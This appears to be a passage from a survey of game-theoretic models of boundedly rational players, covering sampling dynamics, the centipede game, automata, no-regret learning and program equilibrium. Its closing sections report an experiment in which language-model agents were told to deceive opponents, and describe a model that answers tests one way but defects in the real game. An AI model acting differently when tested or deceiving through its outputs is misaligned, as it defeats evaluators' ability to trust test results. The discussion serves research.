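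Their conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, which they justify by arguing that people would rather be cheated than be seen as cheats. In an ordinary stag hunt, a defector who meets a cooperator gets at least as much as from mutual defection. Cooperation then wins the imagined comparison only if its coin comes up "cooperate", which has probability *x*, so the procedure no longer moves play in either direction. The model shows that a player can understand a game and still sample, but experiments are needed to test whether people who know the payoffs do so.

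## Populations of players who test and switch

Newcomers leave a sampling equilibrium unchanged, but this does not show that a population would ever reach it or return to it after a disturbance. Showing that requires a model of how play changes over time. Suppose each member of a large population keeps playing one action but reconsiders it at random times. She then tests every action *K* times against fresh opponents, as in S(*K*), and switches to the one that did best. *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) studies processes of this kind. In *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Sethi (2000) had already derived the same equation for a population whose members leave at random and are replaced by newcomers who do the testing.

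### From a steady state to a process

In a large population, chance variations average out, and the share α(*x*) of players using action *x* follows the equation

rate of change of α(*x*) = *w*(*x*, α) − α(*x*).

Here *w*(*x*, α) is the probability that *x* wins the test, and the unit of time is the average interval between one player's revisions. Players adopt *x* at the rate *w*(*x*, α) and abandon it at the rate α(*x*). The share of players using *x* stops changing when these rates are equal, which is the condition for a sampling equilibrium.

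In Ann's game with one test per action, *a* wins with probability 1 − *p*², so *p*, the share of players choosing *a*, changes at the rate 1 − *p*² − *p*. If the population starts at the symmetric Nash equilibrium of 0.75, only 44% of revising players choose *a*, so the share falls to 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.62 after two. If nobody plays *a* at the start, the share rises to 0.53 and then 0.61 over the same periods. The share converges to 0.62 from any starting point, but individuals keep switching. In each unit of time, about 24% of the population switches from *b* to *a*, and as many switch back.

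This convergence depends on players revising at different times. If everybody revised at once, a share of *p* would become 1 − *p*² in the next round. Starting from 0.75, the share would go to 0.44, then 0.81, then 0.35. The swings would widen until the whole population alternated between *a* and *b*.

It also depends on Ann and Bob coming from the same population. Suppose instead that a share *p* of the Anns and a share *q* of the Bobs play *a*. Then *p* changes at the rate 1 − *q*² − *p* and *q* at the rate 1 − *p*² − *q*, so the gap *p* − *q* changes at the rate (*p* − *q*)(*p* + *q* − 1). Near the sampling equilibrium *p* + *q* is about 1.24, so even a tiny gap grows. Unless the shares start exactly equal, the populations end up at one of the Nash equilibria where one side plays *a* and the other plays *b*. Sethi gives a similar example and proves that an equilibrium that is unstable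 in one population remains unstable with two.

### Why dominated actions can persist

In the book-exchange game, where giving is strictly dominated, players who test each action once have one equilibrium with no giving and another with giving. Sethi shows that only the equilibrium with giving is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out.

Suppose a small share ε of the population gives books away. A person revising their choice tests two generous actions, giving one book and giving two, and in each test they meet a giver with probability ε. If they do, the generous action has a payoff of at least 3, while keeping both books against someone who gives nothing has a payoff of 2. A generous action therefore wins with probability about 2ε, which is more than the share ε of the population that is already generous, so generosity spreads. In Sethi's simulation, a population in which 98% kept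 both books moved quickly to the generous equilibrium.

In standard evolutionary models, actions that earn more on average spread faster, so play cannot settle at a state that includes strictly dominated actions. Strict Nash equilibria, where any player who switched alone would earn less, are always stable. Neither result is guaranteed when players test and switch, because an action with a low average payoff can still win a test.

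Sethi generalises the counting argument to show that a strict Nash equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is unstable if, whatever other action an opponent switches to, at least two of the player's own alternatives then earn more than the equilibrium payoff. With three or more players, one alternative is enough, because each test involves at least two opponents who might have switched. In Sethi's three-player prisoner's dilemma, about 28% of players cooperate in the only stable equilibrium. The same theorem implies that when three or more people can contribute to a shared fund, contributing nothing is unstable if each unit contributed returns more than half a unit to every member. Sethi notes that people do contribute in such experiments, but that altruism could explain this.

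### The prisoner's dilemma with repeated tests

The two-player prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative action to test. If players test each action once, cooperation earns more than defection only when the player meets a cooperator while testing cooperation and a defector while testing defection. The share *c* who cooperate therefore changes at the rate *c*(1 − *c*) − *c* = −*c*². Cooperation dies out slowly, and a population that starts with 50% cooperators still has 8% after ten units of time.

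In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich show that a second test can reverse this result. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone cooperator gets −*l* and a lone defector gets 1 + *g*. Suppose a small share ε of players cooperates, and each revising player tests both actions *K* times. With probability of about *K*ε, she meets one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting. Her payoffs then total 1 − (*K* − 1)*l* from cooperating and 0 from defecting. If *K* is at least 2 and *l* is below 1/(*K* − 1), she chooses cooperation, and it spreads because *K*ε is larger than ε. With only one test, she chooses cooperation with probability ε(1 − ε), which is slightly less than the current share ε, so cooperation declines.

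If *g* is also below 1/(*K* − 1), cooperation wins exactly when the player met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. The two counts have the same distribution and sometimes tie, so cooperation wins less than half the time. The population converges to 28% cooperation with two tests per action, 33% with three and 41% with ten. But the condition on the payoffs becomes stricter as *K* rises, so with ten tests *g* and *l* must both be below 1/9. For any fixed payoffs, everybody eventually defects if *K* is large enough.

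Arigapudi and colleagues compare these predictions with 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot game, in which people cooperated 37% of the time on average. Cooperation fell as *l* rose but did not depend on *g*. This favours sampling over quantal response equilibrium, which predicts that cooperation falls with both. The sampling model fits the level of cooperation less well. With two or three tests, it allows at most about 33% cooperation, and only if *l* is below 1 with two tests or below 1/2 with three, but the median *l* in the sessions was 1.

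The same reasoning applies to conventions. Suppose two players each get a positive payoff if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, and some actions give higher payoffs than others. With at least two tests per action, a convention is stable if its payoff is more than 1/*K* of the best convention's payoff, and unstable if it is less. If three or more players have to match, every convention is stable, because meeting one player who deviates is not enough to make another action succeed.

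### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game. Continuing costs the player 1, gives the other player 3 and passes the turn. The version with four decision points, or nodes, has these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at node 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at node 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Player 1 stops at node 3 | 2 | 2 |
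| Player 2 stops at node 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At node 4, player 2 prefers 5 to 4 and stops. Player 1 expects this at node 3 and stops, because 2 is better than 1. The same reasoning applies at nodes 2 and 1, so player 1 stops at once and both get 0. Player 1 also stops at once in every Nash equilibrium. Aumann (1996), in *A Note on the Centipede Game*, shows that player 1 makes this first move if it is common knowledge that players choose rationally at every node they actually reach. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

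People often continue. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, found that even world-class chess players almost never stopped immediately, although Palacios-Huerta and Volij had found that grandmasters always did so against one another. False beliefs about the opponent do not fully explain why people continue. Wang (2015) asked players what they expected their opponents to do. Players maximised their earnings given those stated beliefs less often in the standard game than in a version where the players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Players who care about the joint payoff would also behave this way.

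Test-and-switch players continue without any such concern for the joint payoff. Each player tests complete plans, such as "stop at my second node" or "never stop". Osborne and Rubinstein showed that, with one test per plan and ties broken at random, the share of player 1s who stop at once approaches zero as the game gets longer. Stopping at once pays 0, while any other plan pays −1 if player 2 stops at her first node and at least 1 otherwise. Player 1 therefore chooses to stop at once only if every other plan he tested met an opponent who stopped at her first node. In a long game, this is likely only if nearly all player 2s stop there. But if many player 1s stop at once, a player 2 who tests stopping at her first node often gets 0. That plan can then at best tie with her other plans, and a random draw among many plans rarely selects it.

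Sandholm and colleagues have players break ties by choosing the plan that stops soonest, which is the rule least favourable to cooperation. Everybody stopping immediately is then a rest point, a state where the shares do not change. They prove that this rest point is nevertheless unstable with one test per plan if the game has at least three nodes. Suppose player 1 has *m* nodes and player 2 has *n*, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the small shares of each population who continue at their first node. A player 1 tests *m* plans that continue there, and each meets a cooperative player 2 with probability *e*₂, so *e*₁ changes at a rate of about *m e*₂ − *e*₁. Similarly, *e*₂ changes at a rate of about *n e*₁ − *e*₂. Cooperation therefore grows exponentially at the rate √(*mn*) − 1, which is 1 in a game with four nodes and 4 in a game with ten.

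Cooperative plans then do well against one another and keep spreading until almost everyone uses one of the plans that stop latest or never stop. In the four-node game, the population settles with 11% of player 1s stopping at their first node, 50% at their second and 38% never stopping. Among player 2s, 34% stop at their first node, 42% at their second and 24% never stop, even though those who never stop could only gain by stopping at the last node. The average payoffs are about 0.9 for player 1 and 2.7 for player 2, compared with 0 for both under backward induction.

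Adding nodes at the start of the game barely changes these percentages, because almost nobody stops there. Sandholm and colleagues prove that, at any rest point other than the one where everybody stops immediately, more than 96% of games finish at one of the last five possible endings. They compute the rest points exactly for games with up to six nodes and numerically for games with up to 20. Numerical checks provide most of the support for the claim that play converges to the cooperative state from almost every starting point.

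More tests make cooperation harder to start. In the four-node game, suppose a player 1 tests the plan of never stopping in *K* matches. One opponent never stops, and the others all stop at their first node. His total payoff is 4 − (*K* − 1), which beats the 0 from stopping at once only if *K* is at most 4. With five or more tests, the state where everybody stops at once is stable against small enough disturbances. But for every *K* up to 100 that Sandholm and colleagues examined, having 0.2% of player 1s change their plan was enough to disrupt it.

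Cooperation that has already spread survives much more testing. With 32 tests per plan, 79% of player 1s still continue at the first node, and about 7% of player 2s never stop. These player 2s earn an average of 2.00 per game by never stopping, compared with 2.21 for stopping at the last node. But over 32 tests of each plan, the difference between the average payoffs has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never stopping scores higher about 28% of the time, even though stopping at the last node dominates it.

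With still more tests, play no longer settles down, and the simulated populations cycled for every *K* from 51 to 100. The share of player 1s who continue at the first node varies between 50% and 83% with 50 tests, between 28% and 70% with 100, and between 16% and 45% with 200. This is probably because when most player 1s continue, well-informed player 2s stop early, which makes continuing unprofitable for player 1. Once many player 1s stop at the first node, player 2's plans differ less in payoff, so sampling error leads more player 2s to continue, and cooperation recovers. A rest point still exists in the middle of the cycle, but it is unstable. Sandholm and colleagues therefore warn against using sampling equilibrium or logit equilibrium as a prediction without checking stability.

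### When the rules themselves compete

In all these models, every player follows the same rule, and only the share of players using each action changes. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty have players with different rules compete in their modified stag hunt, where a lone defector loses more than a lone cooperator. Sethi had already shown that, in a game with this payoff order, players who test each action once reach full cooperation whenever anyone cooperates at the start. Cooperation wins the test more often than players use it, so its share *x* grows, at the rate *x*(1 − *x*).

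In Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, two players start with beliefs about each other and mentally simulate a long series of encounters, adjusting their beliefs after each one until the beliefs settle. Each player is either a sampler or an expected-payoff maximiser. The model averages their payoffs over all possible starting beliefs, and evolution then favours the rule that earns more. A rule is evolutionarily stable if a small group using another rule cannot invade a population that uses it.

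One-test sampling is evolutionarily stable for all payoffs with this order, while expected-payoff maximisation is stable for only some of them. Two such samplers end up cooperating from almost any starting beliefs and get 1 each, the highest payoff in the game. Two maximisers can end up defecting and get 0. If a lone cooperator loses 1 and a lone defector loses 2, this happens when both start out believing that the other will cooperate with probability below 25%. Two-test samplers can also end up defecting if a lone cooperator loses more than 1 and a lone defector loses less than twice what the lone cooperator loses.

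The result also holds in finite populations, with a continual inflow of mutants, and against maximisers whose beliefs are random. However, its scope is narrow. The samplers win because the game rewards cooperation and their rule leads them to cooperate, which the rule would not do in an ordinary stag hunt. The model also requires players to know the payoffs and each other's type, while a sampler usually needs to know far less. To make the calculations manageable, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty have each player respond to an average belief instead of averaging the responses to many beliefs.

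### Ties, test sets and fresh opponents

The tie-breaking rule determines whether everyone stopping immediately is a rest point of the centipede game, but it has little effect on where play ends up. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule matters only when *l* is exactly 1/(*K* − 1). In that case, if players break ties evenly, defection is stable with two tests per action and unstable with more.

Players may also test fewer actions. Sandholm and colleagues considered players who compare their current plan in the centipede game with just one other. Cooperation still prevails, but play spreads over more plans because each revising player is less likely to test the most cooperative ones. Testing fewer actions also slows the spread of generosity in the book-exchange game. Suppose each person tests her current action and one other chosen at random. When a small share ε is generous, people who keep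 their books turn generous at a rate of about ε, since they now test only one generous action. When generous people revise, half of them test keeping their books and go back to it, so generosity shrinks at a rate of ε/2. Overall, generosity still grows, but at half the previous rate.

Testing each action against a new opponent matters much more. If a player tested all her actions against the same opponent, a strictly dominated action could never do best, so neither generosity in the book-exchange game nor cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could persist.

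Cooperation would also unravel in the four-node centipede game with one test per plan if players broke ties by stopping sooner. Against any single opponent, a player 2 does at least as well by stopping at the last node as by never stopping, so never stopping disappears among player 2s. Player 1s then have no reason to continue at node 3, and the plans that continue at nodes 2 and 1 disappear in turn. Players who know nothing about one another's reasoning would therefore reach the backward-induction outcome. The assumption that players face new opponents is reasonable in a large, anonymous population, but two players who meet repeatedly must test their actions on each other, and each may react to the other's tests.

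## Programs and learning rules as players

One can model two players who can react to each other by describing each completely as an algorithm. The algorithm can be a machine with a few internal states, a learning rule that shifts towards actions that would have given higher payoffs, or a program that reads the other player's code before acting.

### Machines with a few states

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies an infinitely repeated game between finite automata. Each automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An automaton that always cooperates needs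 only one, and an automaton that responds to a defection by defecting for three rounds needs at least four.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate forever and earn 2 per round. This is still an equilibrium when players are limited to finite automata, but Rubinstein also assumes that states are a burden to maintain, so players prefer the machine with fewer states when average payoffs are equal. Even this weak preference breaks the equilibrium. Neither machine ever enters its defecting state, so Ann can delete hers and still earn 2. Her machine now cooperates whatever happens, so Bob can earn 3 by switching to a machine that always defects.

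A player therefore keeps a threat only if she also uses the state that carries it out in ordinary play. Suppose Ann's machine cooperates for one round, defects until Bob cooperates, and then starts again. Bob's machine is the same but starts by defecting. The two players take turns exploiting each other, and each gets an average payoff of 1. If Bob defects out of turn, Ann's machine stays in its defecting state, which she needs anyway for her own turns to exploit him. Rubinstein proves that steady cooperation is impossible if players must have no reason to change machines at any stage of the game. Either both players get 0, or their average payoffs are both above 0 and add up to 2.

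Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require only that no player wants a different machine at the start. For symmetric games with two actions, they find that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, and that payoffs on the main diagonal are always possible. This makes cooperation possible again. For example, one machine defects until the other player defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again, then starts over. Two copies of it defect once and cooperate from then on. A player who always defected against this machine would average 1.5, and one who always cooperated would get −1 per round. Each player therefore needs both states, but only because of the opening round. After that round, both could drop the defecting state, so this pair fails Rubinstein's stricter test.

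Ann and Bob's original game has an equilibrium that does not rely on threats. If each machine alternates between *a* and *b*, with Ann's starting at *a* and Bob's at *b*, each player gets 4 and 3 in turn, an average of 3.5. Every move is a best response to the other's move in that round. Against an alternating machine, a machine with one state would average 3 by always playing *a*, or 2 by always playing *b*.

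Limits on complexity can also support cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads both players to defect throughout, but a machine has to count rounds to detect the last one. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, describes two results for *n* rounds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium if both automata have at least 2^(*n*−1) states. Neyman showed, roughly, that if the number of states lies between *n*^(1/*k*) and *n*^*k*, and mutual cooperation pays 3, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/*k*.

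*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) penalizes players for using memory instead of for the number of states in their strategy. Tit-for-tat incurs no penalty because it only reacts to the other player's last move. If later payoffs count for less, two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium in any sufficiently long game, however small the penalty. A player could gain by defecting in the last round but would need memory to keep count of the rounds, and when the last round is far enough away, the gain is worth less than the penalty. The memory penalty therefore supports cooperation, unlike Rubinstein's penalty on states, which undermines it by discouraging players from keeping the state they need to punish defection.

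*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) shows that in a repeated zero-sum game between two large machines, a player gains almost no advantage from having a moderately larger one. As both machines grow without limit, the value of the repeated game converges to that of a single round, even if one machine's size is a polynomial function of the other's, such as its square or cube.

### When limited players have no equilibrium

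Limits on what players can do may leave a game without an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso model such limits as a restricted set of policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A restricted equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is the best its player has available against the others. In rock-paper-scissors, players who can only use deterministic policies have no restricted equilibrium, because for any pair of moves, at least one player would do better by switching.

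Bowling and Veloso show that a game with a single payoff table has a restricted equilibrium if every player's available set is convex, meaning that it includes all mixtures of its strategies. Convexity is not enough when the players move between several tables. Their counterexample is a zero-sum game in which the column player's choice of left or right in an opening position largely determines which of two tables comes next. Each player must use the same probabilities in every position. If the row player mixes equally, always choosing left and always choosing right are equally good for the column player, and mixing is worse. Against any other mixture, only one of the two pure choices is best. The column player therefore never wants to mix, but no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium.

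Such limits are common in practice. A robot that cannot distinguish two situations must behave the same way in both, and a policy with a few shared parameters may be unable to change its behaviour in one situation without changing it in others. Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium exists if players discount future rewards and each player can adjust its action probabilities in each situation independently within a convex set. If no equilibrium exists, learners that seek best responses cannot converge when they play one another.

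### Learning rules with low regret

A learning rule can guarantee low average regret even if play never settles. Regret is the difference between what a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout and what the player actually earned. A rule is no-regret if its expected regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other player does.

The multiplicative-weights rule achieves this without a model of the opponent. It gives every action a weight of 1 at the start and updates the weights after each round:

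*w*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ(*t*) · e^(η*r*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *r*ᵢ(*t*) is the payoff that action *i* would have earned against the other player's actual move, and η is a small positive number that sets how fast the player learns. The player chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In an example with η = 0.1, Ann starts out equally likely to play *a* or *b*. Each time Bob plays *a*, action *b* earns one point more than *a*, so after ten such rounds her probability of playing *b* is 73%, and after fifty it is 99%.

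A short calculation shows why regret stays low. Suppose the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with *N* actions and *T* rounds. Let *B* be the total that the best single action would have earned, so its final weight is e^(η*B*). The total weight starts at *N* and grows in each round by a factor of at most e^(η*g* + η²/8), where *g* is the learner's expected payoff in that round. Let *G* be the sum of these expected payoffs. The best action's weight cannot exceed the total weight, so *B* − *G* is at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. With the best choice of η, this bound is √(*T* ln *N*/2). Over 10,000 rounds of her game, Ann's expected payoff would be less than 0.02 points per round below that of the best single action.

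The rule needs only the payoffs of Ann's own actions. An action's total payoff against Bob's moves over *t* rounds equals *t* times its expected payoff against the frequencies of those moves, so Ann plays exactly like someone who expects Bob to repeat his past frequencies and makes logit errors with precision λ = η*t*. An observer cannot tell from her moves whether she forms this belief or only adds up payoffs.

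If all players use no-regret rules, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would earn more on average by committing to a single action in advance while the others kept to the distribution. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, because if every player's average regret is at most ε, no single action would have earned any of them more than ε extra on average against the observed frequencies.

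Alternating between (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) meets this condition. It gives Ann an average of 3.5, whereas against the same moves by Bob she would have averaged 3 by always playing *a* and 2 by always playing *b*. The same is true for Bob. Each player gets 1 point more than in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, which gives each of them 2.5 and is also in the set. Across all coarse correlated equilibria of this game, the average payoff per player ranges from 2.5 to 3.5.

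Alternation is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. If Ann and Bob both use multiplicative weights and one of them starts with a slight lean towards *a*, the difference grows until that player always plays *a* and the other always plays *b*. The prediction is more precise in zero-sum games, where the average strategies of no-regret learners converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### Teaching a learner

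Suppose Bob knows that Ann uses a no-regret rule. If he plays *a* in every round, she will learn to play *b*, and he will earn 4, the highest payoff in the game. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.1, he loses little while she learns, since she will play *a* only about seven times in total. Ann is not making a mistake, because her regret is low and the 3 she earns per round is the most anyone can get against a player who always chooses *a*. But Bob gets the better of the two lopsided equilibria because he does not adapt and she does. If neither adapted and both always played *a*, each would get 2.

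*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows how far this extends to other games. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the other player best-respond. This value is at least as high as the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, a rival can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The rival plays the best strategy to commit to, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose one only rarely.

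In some games a rival can do even better. Multiplicative weights and several other popular rules are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In this example from Deng and colleagues, Bob's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

| Bob's action | Ann plays left | Ann plays middle | Ann plays right |
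|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Bob's Stackelberg value is 0. If he commits to playing bottom more than half the time, Ann chooses middle and he gets −2, and if he plays it less often, none of her replies gives him more than 0 on average. Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds. Ann chooses whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, and Bob plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. Ann plays left in the first half, and its total reaches 5. After Bob switches, this total falls below zero within a few rounds. Middle's total is −500 at the switch and returns to zero only at the very end, so Ann plays right, whose total is always 0. Bob gets 2 in nearly every round of the second half, an average of about 1 over the whole game.

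Ann has almost no regret, since no single action would have earned her more than about 0 over the 1,000 rounds. But in each round in which she played right, middle would have earned her 1. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. It is the sum, over all actions, of how much more the best replacement would have earned in the rounds in which the player chose that action. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's average swap regret approaches zero, a rival cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Blum and Mansour had already shown how to build a learning rule with this property from any no-regret rule.

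*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for a learning rule to hold a rival to about the Stackelberg value. If a rule incurs swap regret *R* against some sequence of payoffs, then in some game a rival can earn *R*/2 more than it would by getting the Stackelberg value every round.

The protection can take a long time to become effective. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a small parameter ε in which the Stackelberg value is 0, but a rival can earn *r*/ε per round while the learner's average regret is *r*, for any *r* up to ε. If ε is 0.01, the rival can still earn half a point per round when the learner's average regret has fallen to 0.005. Games in which players have private information or move in sequence also require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

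None of this helps Ann in the original game, because the 4 that Bob earns is already his Stackelberg value. With only two actions, any no-regret rule also has low swap regret. Low swap regret keeps a rival from earning more than it could by announcing a commitment, but the rival can still make that commitment.

A rival has a weaker guarantee against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a two-learner example in which the rival gets less than the Stackelberg value, if that value is calculated by assuming that the learners respond to a commitment by playing a Nash equilibrium with each other. The rival can still guarantee a version of the value in which the learners' responses can be correlated.

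### Programs that read each other's code

A player can also make a commitment conditional on the other player's procedure. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's code and returns an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 as a Nash equilibrium of this game. The standard example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each player gets 2. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching.

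CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text, not behaviour. If Bob's program has one extra space or a different variable name, both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. Players who write their programs independently would have to match on every character to cooperate.

One fix is to cooperate with any program that provably cooperates in return. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Critch and colleagues introduced. DupocBot searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

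When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic resolves this. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can verify this by examining the code, so a proof of cooperation exists. Critch and colleagues showed that the copies find it if the limit on proof length is large enough.

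Duclaux and colleagues also worked out how DupocBot plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long proof of the mirrored statement. The two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates when CupodBot defected. Both searches fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

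Another repair uses simulation instead of proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) builds on a program by Oesterheld that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and responds to the simulated move, in the simplest version by copying it. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level cooperates without simulating. Every level above copies this move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would average 3ε against this one, compared with 2 for cooperating. Copying a simulated move resembles tit-for-tat's response to the previous round, and Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between games among such programs and repeated games.

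Programs may also see each other only partially. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight hand-written programs that receive a signal about the opponent's identity instead of its code. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes. A program cooperates if, given the signal, the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with is at least α. At α = 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but an equilibrium with full cooperation exists at 0.48. In simulations where higher-earning programs became more common, all populations reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. A few of the matchups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and these results assume one answer to it. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced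 full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Programs in these games must be able to analyse other programs, and language models can now do some of this analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every identifier in the code with a meaningless string. This suggests that it was following the programs' logic and not just recognising famous strategies. Overall, the models were less accurate on strategies that involve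 chance.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. Unlike a proof, a model's interpretation can be wrong. Suppose two programs each cooperate if a model judges that the other will cooperate, and the model is wrong 12% of the time, independently in each case. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each program would average 1.76, while an ordinary defector would average 0.36 against either of them. Code written to mislead the model is a greater danger. A defector would gain if its code fooled the model more than about 59% of the time, and testing the model on honestly written strategies would not measure how often that would happen.

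Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight language model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent submitted a Python program that played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each could then read its opponent's latest program and revise its own. The researchers instructed some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

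The instructions affected the programs. Another language model, acting as judge, rarely classified programs as feints except those of the deceptive agents, and found that these agents most often tried to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. They did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. They became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, and more complex in the coin game, where one program simulated its opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves before choosing.

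The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence for this is limited. Each program played ten rounds in a row, and tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in repeated play without reading any code. The agents' move away from code analysis suggests that they increasingly relied on this kind of strategy. A program equilibrium also requires that no player could do better by switching to another program, but the experiment did not search for better programs. The evolutionary analysis compared only the average payoffs of the three types of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, while in the coin game the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

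### What the other player has to know

The theorem about coarse correlated equilibria does not require players to know anything about one another's procedures, so it also applies to opaque players whose regret is low. An observer who knows a player's payoffs can calculate that player's regret from a record of play, but the result covers only the opponents in that record. A no-regret guarantee covers every possible sequence of opponents' moves, and establishing it requires access to the player's rule.

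To teach Ann, Bob has to know her payoffs and know that her regret will be low, but he doesn't need to know her exact rule. Hiding her rule gives her little protection in the original game, because Bob can play *a* for a while and see whether she moves to *b*. To beat the Stackelberg value, he also has to know that she follows the running totals, which he can calculate from her payoffs and his own past moves.

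An equilibrium between automata depends on states that may never appear in play. Tit-for-tat and a machine that always cooperates behave identically as long as the other player cooperates. Bob can find out which one he faces only by defecting. If he then returns to cooperation, he gains 1 point in total against the unconditional cooperator and loses 2 against tit-for-tat.

Program equilibrium needs the most information, and proof is the first method to fail when the procedure is opaque. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, but that simulation still works. CliqueBot's comparison also works, because a program can check whether two sets of weights are identical without understanding either. Simulation and comparison both require access to the weights and assurance that those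 weights will play the game.

If Bob can only ask Ann's model test questions, she can replace it with a model that gives the same answers but defects in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, the pure program equilibria produce exactly the pure Nash outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Tests can deter such a substitution only if the model cannot distinguish them from the real game.

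## When players' beliefs about one another can be correct

A player who cannot read the other's code can still form a belief about how the other will behave. When both players do this, their beliefs are hard to get right, because each player's behaviour depends on what that player expects of the other.

### What two players have to know

*Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions under which players' knowledge about each other leads to an equilibrium. It uses the term "conjecture" for a player's belief about the other's action. If two players each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational (best-responds to their own conjecture) and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even if none of this is common knowledge.

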